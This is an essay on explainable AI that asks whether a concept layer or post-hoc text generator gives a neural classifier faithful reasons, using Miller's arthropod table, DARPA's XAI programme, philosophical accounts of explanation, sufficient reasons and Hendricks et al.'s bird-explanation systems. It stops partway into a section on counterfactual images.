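# Can a neural classifier give acceptable reasons if a model of named concepts is added to it?

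## The classifier, the spider and the proposal to add a model

A neural classifier is a trained network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one of a fixed set of labels. People use these classifiers to sort family photos, read handwriting and identify the species of an animal in a picture. The classifier outputs a label, usually with a probability, but without a reason for it. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to supply such reasons. One long-standing proposal is to add a semantic layer to the network. This layer represents the input by named concepts, which are properties with ordinary names, such as "eight legs", that can be true or false of the animal in the picture. It then relates those concepts to the labels by weights, rules or a model. A system with such a layer could explain a label by outputting "because it has eight legs".

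### From pixels to a label

A photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers. A colour picture 200 pixels wide and 200 high has 40,000 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, so the list has 120,000 numbers. The first layer of the network consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies some of those numbers by its own weights and adds up the products. In a common design, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and so on up to the last layer, which holds one score per label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If a picture scores 4 for spider, 1 for beetle and 0 each for bee and fly, then spider gets a probability of about 0.92 and beetle about 0.05.

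Training sets the weights, without anyone choosing them. It starts from random weights, runs a labelled picture through the layers, compares the output with the right label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next picture. In Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, John Launchbury, who headed an office at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, speaks of 50,000 or 100,000 such rounds and calls neural networks "spreadsheets on steroids". *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper that reported a big drop in error rates, describes a network with 500,000 neurons and 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

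Someone who wants to know why that network labelled a picture "spider" can inspect every number in it, but the weights don't explain the label, because the same 60 million are applied to every picture. The final probability adds only a degree of confidence to the label. Launchbury makes this point about a picture labelled "cat", where the most a classifier could give as a reason is that it did its calculations and "cat came out as highest probability".

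That leaves the outputs of the neurons in the middle layers, which are easier to understand than the term "black box" suggests. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, many of them in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Neurons in its early layers respond to edges and curves, and neurons in later layers respond to features such as floppy ears and wheels. The team traced how the network builds a dog-head detector out of detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. They think most neurons, or at least most of the right combinations of neurons, can be understood in this way, but acknowledge that the field is divided on this.

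Still, Olah and colleagues needed seven lines of evidence to make the case for curve detectors alone, and some neurons can't be described by a single name. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle feature shared by the three. OpenAI found a neuron in its vision system CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. A high output from that neuron is decent evidence that the image contains something related to spiders, but it is a poor reason to think the image shows an animal with eight legs.

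So none of these numbers is yet a reason that anyone could state. To turn one into a reason, somebody has to name it, check that the name fits, and show that the number affected the label, none of which the classifier does on its own.

### Miller's arthropods

The spider example comes from Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 200 papers about explanation from the social sciences, because he thought that most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. To tie the material together he imagined a highly accurate program that sorts pictures of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) for entomologists, and that comes with an explanation function. He gave it a simple lay model of four types:

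| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Miller then wrote a short dialogue between a user and the program. The user first asks why an image carries the label Spider instead of Beetle. Spiders and beetles differ in every column except the stinger, but the scripted reply cites only the legs: the animal in the image has eight, as spiders do, and beetles have six. One difference is enough to separate the two types. (It is also possible to compute, from a table like this, the smallest set of features that settles a label, a "sufficient reason".)

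The user then asks how the program arrived at eight legs and not six. The program replies that it counted them, and it shows the image with the legs highlighted. The user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled Spider. The user points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the program did not call this animal an octopus. The program replies that its function is "only to classify arthropods".

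Each of these replies needs different information. The first needs the table and the feature values for this image, and the second needs a link from a feature back to the pixels. The third needs access to facts about the program's training data, and the fourth needs a statement of what the program is for. Miller thinks it would be hard to derive such answers from the algorithm that produced the label. He describes a "cleaner solution", which is to put a more abstract, symbolic model alongside the algorithm. This "model of self", as he calls it, records when the program detects certain properties and assigns certain categories, and an explanation function can reason over it.

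Miller says that the dialogue is idealised, and it takes a lot for granted. His imaginary program already sorts animals by their legs, eyes and wings, but a network trained on nothing but pictures and labels contains a leg count only if training happened to produce one. The reply about the training set also depends on someone or something having counted the legs in the training pictures. The octopus is an easy challenge. A scorpion, which has no row in Miller's table, would be harder because it has eight legs and is an arthropod, so neither the first reply nor the last would deal with it.

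### DARPA's cat and the reasoning engine

DARPA had been making a similar proposal on a larger scale, as part of its account of three waves of AI. In the first wave, experts wrote their knowledge down as rules, as tax accountants did for the program TurboTax. These systems reason well over the facts they are given, but they can't perceive or learn. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that early logical systems could provide a trace of their inference steps, which served as the basis for explanations but fell short of what users needed. The second wave is statistical learning, including neural classifiers, which perceives and learns well but reasons very little. The third wave was meant to combine these abilities. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, Gunning describes its aim as systems that "construct explanatory models for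 classes of real world phenomena".

In Launchbury's cat example, the third-wave system would cite the ears, paws, fur and other features that led to its conclusion, instead of giving only the highest probability. A second example in the Technica Curiosa article, about handwriting, shows more clearly what kind of model he had in mind. The program has a model of how a hand moves to form each digit, and it labels a character by finding the model that fits best, so the same model decides the label and explains it. Although people also describe Miller's model of self as adding a model to a classifier, that model is separate from the algorithm that makes the decision. Concept bottleneck models are of Launchbury's kind, because they first predict named concepts and then compute the label from those predictions alone.

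DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017, with eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth to work on the psychology of explanation. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sums up the goal in one slide. Under "Today", a network outputs "This is a cat (p = .93)", and the user is left with questions such as why the network did that, why it didn't do something else, and when to trust it. Under "Tomorrow", the same label comes with "fur, whiskers, and claws" and an image patch that shows a feature.

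The programme had three strategies. Some teams would modify deep networks so that they learn features people can understand, some would use more structured models from the start, and others would treat a finished network as a black box and infer an approximate, more readable model from its behaviour. All three responded to a worry that the most accurate methods are the least explainable. DARPA illustrated this worry with a graph that it labelled "notional", so the graph is not evidence for it.

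Another of Gunning's slides has the kind of sentence a user seems to want, identifying a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. Gunning and Aha mention one way to get such sentences, which is to extend image-captioning methods and train a second network that generates explanations "without explicitly identifying the original network's semantic features". A sentence produced this way could be true of the bird in the picture, and of downy woodpeckers in general, but have nothing to do with how the first network reached its label.

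The proposal had grown by September 2018, when DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing programmes. One of the reasons it gave was that second-wave systems cannot explain their results to users.

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017), a short position paper from the same period, makes the most explicit argument for adding a *reasoner* as well as names. It sorts systems by what they offer a user. An opaque system offers only its output. With an interpretable system, the user can also study the mathematics, for instance by comparing the weights in a regression. A comprehensible system emits symbols, most often words, along with its output, and the user has to work out how the two are related. A classifier that printed "eight legs, no wings" beside the label "spider" would be comprehensible in this sense.

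Doran and colleagues object to leaving that last step to the user. A person who knows no zoology can't take it, and two people with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. Doran and colleagues therefore propose adding a knowledge base, which stores how the concepts are related, and a reasoning engine, which uses those relations to deduce how the emitted symbols bear on the decision. Miller's table could serve as a very small knowledge base. The engine would derive "spider" from "eight legs" and the fact that only one of the four types has eight legs, and it could print the derivation. The paper calls a system "truly explainable" only if it does this reasoning itself.

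The paper sketches this design but reports no test of it. It also concedes that a comprehensible system can be opaque, emitting useful symbols while its mechanism stays hidden. This concession matters more than the paper acknowledges. If someone attaches a reasoning engine to such a system, the derivation proves that "spider" follows from "eight legs", but not that the classifier used the legs to reach "spider". Doran and colleagues set out to explain how the model makes its decisions, and the derivation doesn't do that.

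### The argument in four premises

Neither Miller nor DARPA nor Doran's group lays the case out in steps, but it seems to need these four:

1. People who ask why a classifier gave a label want reasons in terms of named features.
2. A bare classifier has no such reasons to offer.
3. A layer of named concepts, together with a model of the classes, supplies them.
4. What it supplies are the system's own reasons, and good ones.

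The support for premise 1 comes mostly from research on how people explain things to each other, and user studies are needed to find out whether the same holds when a machine explains. Premise 2 is right about what a classifier outputs, but it is less certain as a claim about what is inside, given how many nameable detectors Olah's team found. Premise 3 implicitly requires that the unit named "eight legs" respond to legs, and not to webs or to dark blobs on white walls.

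Premise 4 claims both that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the decision, and that it is a justification, meaning that it gives a reason to believe the label. An explanation can justify a label without being faithful. iNaturalist, a platform where people post and identify pictures of wild organisms, describes a study that used computer vision on its images and found that many more insects mimic spiders than anyone had thought, including moths that resemble jumping spiders. Suppose a classifier that goes by overall look labels both a real jumping spider and one of these moths "spider", and an added layer attaches "because it has eight legs" to every picture with that label. For the real spider, the sentence is true and supports the label well, though legs played no part in the decision. The moth gets the same sentence, but both the sentence and the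 label are wrong, and a user who trusted the explanation for the spider has no warning of this.

When DARPA drew its cat slide, getting a system to produce the words "fur, whiskers, and claws" was a research goal. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, now write such sentences fluently. iNaturalist has suggested using them to explain its classifier's species identifications. Scientific American reports that the organisation wanted to offer "a why" with each suggestion and planned a demonstration by the end of 2025. The magazine also reports that the announcement met with a backlash, in good part over the environmental impact of generative AI. The plan was apparently to synthesise tips from members' comments about how to tell species apart. Those tips could be excellent, but they would give the naturalists' reasons and contain no information about what the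 classifier had computed.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. A vision-language model can write a fluent sentence about legs for almost any picture of a spider, so a concept layer is no longer needed just to produce one. An added layer might still connect that sentence to the classifier's decision.

Having the features in words does not guarantee such a connection. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) reports that researchers gave a general-purpose AI model a camera-trap picture from Colombia, the location, and a description of the animal's posture, movement, face and tail. The model proposed *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a mammal whose known range does not include Colombia. An expert identified the animal as a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*. This is a single case, and the report doesn't include any reasons the model gave, but the location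 in the prompt counted against the answer.

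## What the question "why is this a spider?" asks for

Someone who asks "why is this a spider?" about a labelled photograph may want to know what makes the animal a spider, or what led the software to output "spider". Or they may doubt the label and want a reason to believe it. English uses "why" and "because" for all three, so "because it has eight legs" sounds like an answer to any of these questions.

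### Explaining a fact and supporting a claim

In his 1960s essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished two kinds of why-question. An explanation-seeking question takes a fact for granted and asks why it holds, as in "Why do the planets move in ellipses?" A reason-seeking, or epistemic, question asks for grounds for believing a claim, without presupposing that the claim is true. One of his examples is the claim that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music. Someone who asks "why?" in response wants evidence, and may end up rejecting the claim.

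By this test, "What makes the animal a spider?" and "What led the software to its output?" are both explanation-seeking questions, but the first assumes that the animal is a spider, while the second assumes only that the software output "spider". If the animal is really a moth that mimics jumping spiders, the first question has no answer, because nothing makes the moth a spider. The second can still be answered by citing whatever in the pixels raised the score for "spider". The doubter can also get an answer of sorts, because the moth's appearance is some evidence, though misleading, that it is a spider.

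"Because it has eight legs" can answer someone who doubts that the animal is a spider. If they can count the legs in the photograph and know that only spiders have eight among the animals in question, they have a reason to believe the label. If the question is why the classifier chose that label, the same answer is correct only if the legs caused the output, and finding that out requires experiments.

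The sentence hardly explains what makes the animal a spider. The philosopher Peter Lipton (2006), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, wrote that superficial properties sometimes make a thing the kind of thing it is, and sometimes don't. An island is an island because water surrounds it, but what makes something a dog is less obvious and presumably has to do with its genetics. Spiders seem to be like dogs in this respect. Ancestry and inherited anatomy make an animal a spider, and one that loses a leg in an accident is still a spider. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018), a more technical sequel to Miller's survey, includes a seven-legged spider, for which its model of the arthropod program outputs "Unknown". That output is defensible for a program that classifies by appearance, but it doesn't affect what the animal is.

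Philosophers use the term *constitutive* for explanations of what makes something the case. Shamik Dasgupta reports that when he explains this idea to non-philosophers, they recognise it immediately and offer examples from biology, economics or cooking. So a user who asks "why is this a spider?" could quite easily want a constitutive explanation, and get a leg count in reply.

Hempel thought that an adequate explanation of an event shows that the event was to be expected, and so also gives grounds for believing that it happened. He also thought that grounds for believing something need not explain it. For example, measurements can give excellent grounds for believing that the direction of the Earth's magnetic field varies over the day without explaining why it does.

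Explaining a classifier's decision, however well, does not by itself justify the decision. Hempel's principle only supports belief in the fact that the explanation explains. A complete account of how a network arrived at "spider" gives grounds for believing that it output "spider", which we already knew. To conclude that the animal is a spider, we also need to know that a network working in that way is usually right about spiders.

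### "It has eight legs because it is a spider"

The sentence also sounds right the other way round, as "it has eight legs because it is a spider." Psychologists call this a formal explanation, which explains a property of a thing by the kind of thing it is. Prasada and Dillingham (2009), in *Representation of Principled Connections*, argue that people link a kind to some of its properties by principled connections, which differ from logical, statistical and causal ones. Having four legs is linked to being a dog in this way, but being brown is not, however many dogs are brown.

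People can pick up such a connection from very little information. *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (2021) describes an experiment in which a single sentence about an invented kind, such as "It has fur because it is a blick", was enough for participants to draw further conclusions about the link between the property and the kind.

An obvious complaint about "because it is a spider" is that it looks like a tautology. *Are formal explanations mere placeholders or pointers?* (2023) sets out two responses. Formal explanations may explain something in their own right as well as being placeholders for a fuller explanation, or they may only be placeholders. For a spider's legs, the fuller explanation would presumably describe their evolution and development.

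The two sentences aren't circular as long as one supports a belief and the other explains a fact. For example, smoke is evidence of fire, and fire explains smoke. The two sentences would be circular if an added layer filled in "eight legs" only because the label was "spider", and the leg count would then add no support for the label.

### Fact and foil

Even when it's clear which kind of "why" the user means, it may be unclear which alternative they have in mind. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, discusses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen: why did Adam eat the apple? "Because he was hungry" may explain why he ate it rather than throwing it away, but not why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. What happened is the *fact*, and the alternative that didn't happen is the *foil*, which questioners often leave unstated. Miller retells the story of the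 bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

Lipton's rule for such questions, which Miller adopts, is the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of not-Q. The condition can make a question easier to answer. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, though it doesn't explain why he went out that evening. The condition also rules out some true statements as answers. Kate's having written a good essay doesn't explain why she won the essay prize rather than Frank if Frank wrote a good one too. Likewise, "it has no stinger" is true of a spider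 but doesn't explain why it is a spider rather than a beetle, because beetles in Miller's table have no stinger either.

Some philosophers think the foil adds nothing. On their view "why P rather than Q?" is just two ordinary questions, "why P?" and "why not Q?", asked together. Gijsbers has what seems to me a decisive reply, so the dispute need not detain us long:

 the word "rather" allows the person answering to take it as given that either P or Q happened, and to say only what decided between them. Imagine someone who hates contemporary plays but loathes older ones. That preference explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, and leaves it a mystery why he went to a play.

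Miller uses a structural causal model to turn the Difference Condition into a definition. Such a model consists of variables and functions that determine each variable's value from the others, so one can compute what would have happened if a variable had been different. In the arthropod model, the animal's true type determines its five features, and those features determine the output. A contrastive cause is a pair of settings for the same features. The actual values must help to cause the fact, the alternative values would help to cause the foil, and any feature with the same value in both is excluded. For "bee rather than fly", the contrastive cause is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so those features are excluded. Miller notes that someone who knew only the number of wings could still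 give a satisfactory answer.

He treats "why did this picture get the label 'bee' when that one got 'fly'?" as a separate type of question, because both outputs occurred and we don't need to imagine an alternative. Gijsbers would count it as two explanations that apply the same generalisation twice.

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, trace faults in Miller's definition to the older definition of explanation on which he built it. In one standard example, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire. If the person asking has ruled nothing out beforehand, the older definition gives no explanation of the fire, although "lightning" and "a match" are both natural ones. McAreavey and Liu offer two repaired versions, both of which still require an explanation to cite a difference between fact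 and foil.

### Choosing one cause among many

A foil can shorten the list of causes and still leave more than one. Miller's paper borrows an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, dry hay and the absence of sprinklers. People cite the cigarette because the other conditions hold in most barns, and most barns don't burn. Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI*, quotes N. R. Hanson's example of a road death. The physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister a negligent driver, the carriage-builder a faulty brake, and the civic planner tall shrubbery at the turning. All of them are right, and each has picked the cause that matters for their own work.

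Miller's imaginary program cites only one of the four differences between a spider and a beetle, the number of legs. That may be a good choice for a person looking at a photograph, since most people can count legs, while a spider's eyes are small and often out of view. But being easy to see doesn't make legs any better than wings at separating spiders from beetles, and it isn't evidence that a network used the legs.

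### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists have an exact version of "enough to settle the label", called a sufficient reason. It is a set of the input's feature values that keeps the label the same however the other features change, and no smaller part of the set does so. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced the idea as a "PI-explanation", and Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call it a sufficient reason in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*.

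One example is a classifier for college admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have high grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are low. The decision to admit him has two sufficient reasons: that he passed the exam and has work experience, and that he passed the exam and has applied before. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she has no work experience and is applying for the first time. The only sufficient reason for admitting her is that she passed the exam and has high grades.

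Miller's table is small enough to work through by hand. We choose some of the values in one row and cross out every other row that differs on at least one of them. If only the original row is left, the chosen values are sufficient. If dropping any one of them would also restore another row, they are a sufficient reason.

| Label | Sufficient reasons, if the animal must be one of the four types |
|---|---|
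| Spider | eight legs; eight eyes; no compound eyes; no wings |
| Beetle | two eyes |
| Bee | a stinger; four wings |
| Fly | five eyes and no stinger; five eyes and two wings |

For the spider, each of the four values is enough alone, so the table gives no reason to prefer legs. The missing stinger is the only feature that plays no part. The beetle has a single sufficient reason, its number of eyes, because it matches the fly on everything else. The fly needs two features. Its five eyes exclude everything but the bee, and either the missing stinger or the two wings excludes the bee. Without the eyes, the fly's other features can't exclude the beetle.

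Darwiche and Hirth allow "the decision was made because X" only when X is the sole sufficient reason. By this rule, Susan got in because she passed the exam and had high grades, but no single property of Greg's can follow "because". In the table's examples, the rule allows "beetle, because it has two eyes" but not "spider, because it has eight legs". One can say only that eight legs are *a* reason. Their "complete reason" joins all the sufficient reasons with "or": eight legs, or eight eyes, or no compound eyes, or no wings.

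Few ordinary speakers would reject "because it has eight legs" just because the animal also lacks wings. Still, the rule reflects a real difference. The other three features would be enough to identify the spider if its leg count were wrong, but nothing else in the beetle's row would identify it without the correct eye count.

In a parallel body of work, the computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation, and they pair it with a contrastive explanation. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can change the label. A fly turns into a beetle if the number of eyes changes, and into a bee if the stinger and the wings both change. Turning it into a spider takes a change of eyes and three other features, but that set is not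 minimal, because changing the eyes alone already changes the label. The contrastive explanations for "fly" are therefore the eyes, and the stinger together with the wings.

Each kind of explanation determines the other. According to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the abductive explanations are exactly the smallest sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this rule to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults in the 1980s. For the fly, such a set must contain the eyes and either the stinger or the wings, which gives the two entries in the table. A sufficient reason is therefore a single set of features that answers the "rather than" question for every foil.

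### How the foil changes the answer

Someone who names a foil needs less information. The only answer to "Why is it a fly rather than a beetle?" is that it has five eyes and a beetle has two. "Why is it a fly rather than a bee?" has two possible answers, the missing stinger and the two wings. The number of eyes is irrelevant here because bees also have five. A system that always gave the same reason for "fly" would either leave out what one user wanted to know or tell another user something irrelevant.

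The foil matters less for the spider, because legs, eyes, compound eyes and wings each separate it from all three other types. Any one of them answers the question, whichever type the user had in mind. The missing stinger answers it only when the foil is a bee.

But a single difference may not be enough. "Five eyes, not two" explains why a fly isn't a beetle, but a bee also has five eyes, so it doesn't show that the animal is a fly. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define an answer that deals with both halves of "why P but not Q?". It consists of a statement true of the fact, a matching statement true of the foil, and a context that both share. Together with the context, the first statement must guarantee P without Q, and the second must guarantee Q without P. The whole answer must be as short as possible. In their example of a cat and a dog, "cannot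 fly" isn't a difference between the two, but it may belong in the context because it separates both from crows. For the fly and the beetle, a shortest answer is "both have two wings, but a fly has five eyes and a beetle has two".

Geibinger and colleagues tried this on a decision tree trained to distinguish three species of iris. For one flower, they asked why the tree had chosen versicolor and not virginica. The shared context was a petal between 2.45 and 4.75 centimetres long, and the difference was a petal width of at most 1.65 centimetres. They also proved that most of the problems they studied belong to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, so a computation that takes a minute with five features may be infeasible with thousands.

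### Sufficient among which animals?

All of these results assume that the animal belongs to one of the four types. The values in Miller's table could combine in 72 ways (two numbers of legs, three numbers of eyes, and so on), but only four of those combinations appear in the table. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) proved that excluding impossible combinations never makes reasons longer and sometimes makes them shorter. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "A and not B" can be shortened to "A", which already implies "not B". Naming a foil has the same effect, since it excludes every type but two.

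Without the restriction, all 72 combinations are possible, and the spider's short reasons disappear. Miller's model labels any combination that isn't a row "Unknown", so changing any one of the spider's five values changes the label to "Unknown". The only sufficient reason for "spider" is then the entire row, including the missing stinger. Adding animals to the table has a milder effect. With a fifth row for the scorpion, which has eight legs and a stinger, "eight legs" would no longer be a sufficient reason for "spider", but "eight legs and no stinger" would be.

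The choice of which cases to allow also determines whether a sufficient reason can reveal anything about how a system works. Suppose one program outputs "spider" whenever it counts eight legs, and another does so whenever it finds no wings. They agree about spiders on all four types in the table. Gorji and Rubin require that two classifiers which agree on every possible case have the same reasons, so both programs get all four of the spider's sufficient reasons. These include "eight eyes", although neither program looks at eyes. That reason is acceptable as grounds for believing the label, but wrong as an account of what produced it.

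Once all 72 combinations count, each program has only one sufficient reason for "spider". It is eight legs for the leg-counter and no wings for the wing-checker. Each program could then be said to answer "spider" because of that feature, even by Darwiche and Hirth's strict rule. But someone could tell the programs apart from their answers only by showing them an animal that isn't in the table, such as one with eight legs and a pair of wings.

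## Reasons written after the decision is made

A program can also output "because it has eight legs" without checking legs or wings. It needs only the label "spider" and a component that has learned what people write about spiders. In the mid-2010s, researchers built roughly similar explainers, in which a network chooses the label and a language component then writes a reason from the picture and the label.

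In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) described the first such system they knew of, for photographs of birds. They distinguished *introspection* explanations, which report how the network arrived at its output ("This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation"), from *justification* explanations, which relate the output to what anyone can see in the picture ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because a person who knows no computer vision can do little with filter 2. That is reasonable, but a justification only answers Hempel's reason-seeking question, the one a doubter asks, and leaves open what led the network to the label.

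### Fitting both the bird and the species

Hendricks and colleagues required a sentence to be true of the bird in the picture and to set its species apart from others. "A large bird on the water with a white neck and a black back" is true of a western grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species is the same for every picture, so it may include a feature that the bird in the picture lacks. Their explanation for the grebe lists a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye, and the red eye rules out the albatross.

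The system uses a bird classifier that labels 84% of pictures correctly. The classifier supplies the label and 8,192 numbers from its second-to-last layer that summarise the picture. A sentence generator then produces one word at a time, computing a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the picture, the label and the words so far, and drawing the next word from those probabilities. The label is also given as a list of numbers, the average of a language model's internal state over training sentences. So even without the picture, the generator has something like a summary of how people describe western grebes.

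The system prints "This is a western grebe because" and the generator completes the sentence, so "because" would come before any completion, however the generator produced it.

Training pursued two goals at once. It adjusted the generator's weights to raise this sum, in which λ sets the importance of the second part:

log p(human sentence | picture, label) + λ × average of p(label | generated sentence)

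The first part is the *relevance loss* with its sign reversed, because a loss is minimized. It takes a sentence that a person wrote about the picture and adds up the log probabilities that the generator gives each word after the ones before it. The sentences came from an extension of the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has 11,788 pictures of 200 North American species, with five sentences for each picture. The people who wrote them described the birds without explaining why each belonged to its species, so a generator that copied them perfectly could still produce "This is a white bird with grey wings", which fits several species.

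The second part, the *discriminative reward*, is meant to prevent that. The generator writes a whole sentence, and a separate network, which receives the sentence but not the picture, outputs a probability for each species. The reward is the probability of the correct species. For example, if the four types in Miller's table are equally common, "it has eight legs" gets a reward of 1 under the label "spider", while "it has no stinger" gets only a third, because beetles and flies have no stinger either. Drawing a word at random isn't differentiable, so the team used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. It samples a sentence, computes the reward, and makes the word choices in that sentence more probable in proportion to the reward.

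The reward is computed without the picture. "It has eight legs" would get a reward of 1 under the label "spider" even if the picture showed a moth. Only the relevance loss ties the sentence to the picture, and the generator can partly reduce that loss by using the label too, because most people who describe a cardinal presumably mention red.

### How the sentences scored

To find out which ingredients mattered, Hendricks and colleagues compared five versions of the generator:

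| Version | Gets the picture | Gets the label | Trained with the reward | Match with people's sentences (higher is better) | Rank of the right species out of 200 (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank, 1 to 5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | no | yes | no | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | yes | no | no | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Description plus label | yes | yes | no | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
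| Description plus reward | yes | no | yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Full explanation | yes | yes | yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The match score, CIDEr, counts the phrases a generated sentence shares with sentences people wrote about the same picture, and gives rarer phrases more weight. The species rank comes from comparing the generated sentence with sentences people wrote about each of the 200 species.

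The full version scored best on every measure. The network that computes the reward could identify the species from 59% of the full version's sentences, compared with 22% of the plain descriptions and 22% of the sentences written by people. The generator had therefore become much better than the people it learned from at writing sentences that reveal the species.

The bird watchers' first-place ranking is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of them took part, they ranked sentences for 91 pictures, and the mean ranks run from 2.78 to 3.22, when random ranking would give every version about 3. The definition version, which gets the label but never the picture, came second in the paper's table, although the text puts the description version second. The definition version also matched people's sentences about individual pictures slightly better than the version that had the picture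 but no label. For these birds, the label alone was enough to produce a passable explanation of a picture.

The picture had some effect. The definition version described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, the feature from Gunning's slide. The full version mentioned the spot for a bird that had one, and a striped head for a bird that didn't. But Hendricks and colleagues also kept the picture and changed the label. When they labelled a picture of a cliff swallow "painted bunting", the system described a small bird with "a red belly and a blue head", colours that the swallow did not have.

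The classifier misclassified 16% of pictures. For those, the generator would receive the wrong label, and since its training favoured sentences that fit the label, it would tend to give a reason for the wrong species of bird.

### Checking the phrases against the picture

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) took up this problem two years later in *Grounding Visual Explanations*. They wrote that generators like theirs may mention attributes that are typical of the class but absent from the picture. If an attribute is common enough within a class, a generator can learn to justify the label by naming it "without even looking at the image". They call the sentences they want *rationalizations*, apparently without meaning it as a criticism. They still aimed to give the evidence for a decision, not to explain how the network works.

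To fix this, they added a phrase critic, which chooses among sentences from the 2016 generator. For each picture, the generator writes 100 candidates. A set of grammatical rules cuts each candidate into short phrases, such as "red beak" or "black face". A grounding model, pretrained on a different collection of pictures, then finds the region that best fits each phrase and returns a box and a score. The scores of different phrases aren't directly comparable. A correct "yellow belly" may score well below a correct "yellow eye" because a belly has vaguer outlines. The phrase critic therefore uses all of a sentence's phrases, regions and scores to compute a single number for how well the sentence fits the picture. The system discards candidates that the generator gives a low probability, such as sentences that mention a long neck twice, and prints the best remaining one.

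The critic learned from pairs of sentences. One was true of the picture, and the other was a false version with a colour, size or body part changed, so that "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak". The training loss was

max(0, score of the false sentence − score of the true sentence + 1)

which reaches zero only when the true sentence outscores the false one by at least 1. The team had first considered using sentences about other pictures as the false ones, but these were often either too obviously wrong to teach anything or accidentally right.

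Paid annotators then checked the phrases for 2,000 test pictures. A phrase counted as correct if two out of three annotators could see what it described in the picture. In the paper's table, every phrase was correct in 62.0% of the sentences that the critic chose, against 52.1% without the critic (the text gives 59.7% and 51.5%). Choosing by the average grounding score gave 49.9%, no better than not checking. The critic helped, but about two in five of the sentences it chose still described something that wasn't in the picture. In one failure, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the sentence described the beak as red.

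The boxes may be as useful as the critic. In 42% of cases, annotators found an explanation more informative with boxes drawn around the features, and in another 49% they found it equally informative. A box lets the user check a phrase against the image, as the highlighted legs do in Miller's dialogue.

The phrase critic can also help answer "rather than" questions. To explain why a crested auklet isn't a red-faced cormorant, the system collects phrases typical of the cormorant, picks the one that fits the auklet's picture worst, and negates it: the bird does not have a long flat bill. This resembles Lipton's Difference Condition, except that Lipton requires a cause. The bill differs between the two birds, but it may not have influenced the classifier.

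That limit applies to the whole design. A critic can check whether a reason is true of the picture, but the classifier makes its decision before the system writes any candidate sentences, so the check can't show whether the reason led to the decision.

### Animals with an extra leg

A vision-language model both processes the picture and generates the sentence, so we might expect the sentence to match what the picture shows. Researchers have tested this with counterfactual images, which are edited so that the usual answer is wrong.

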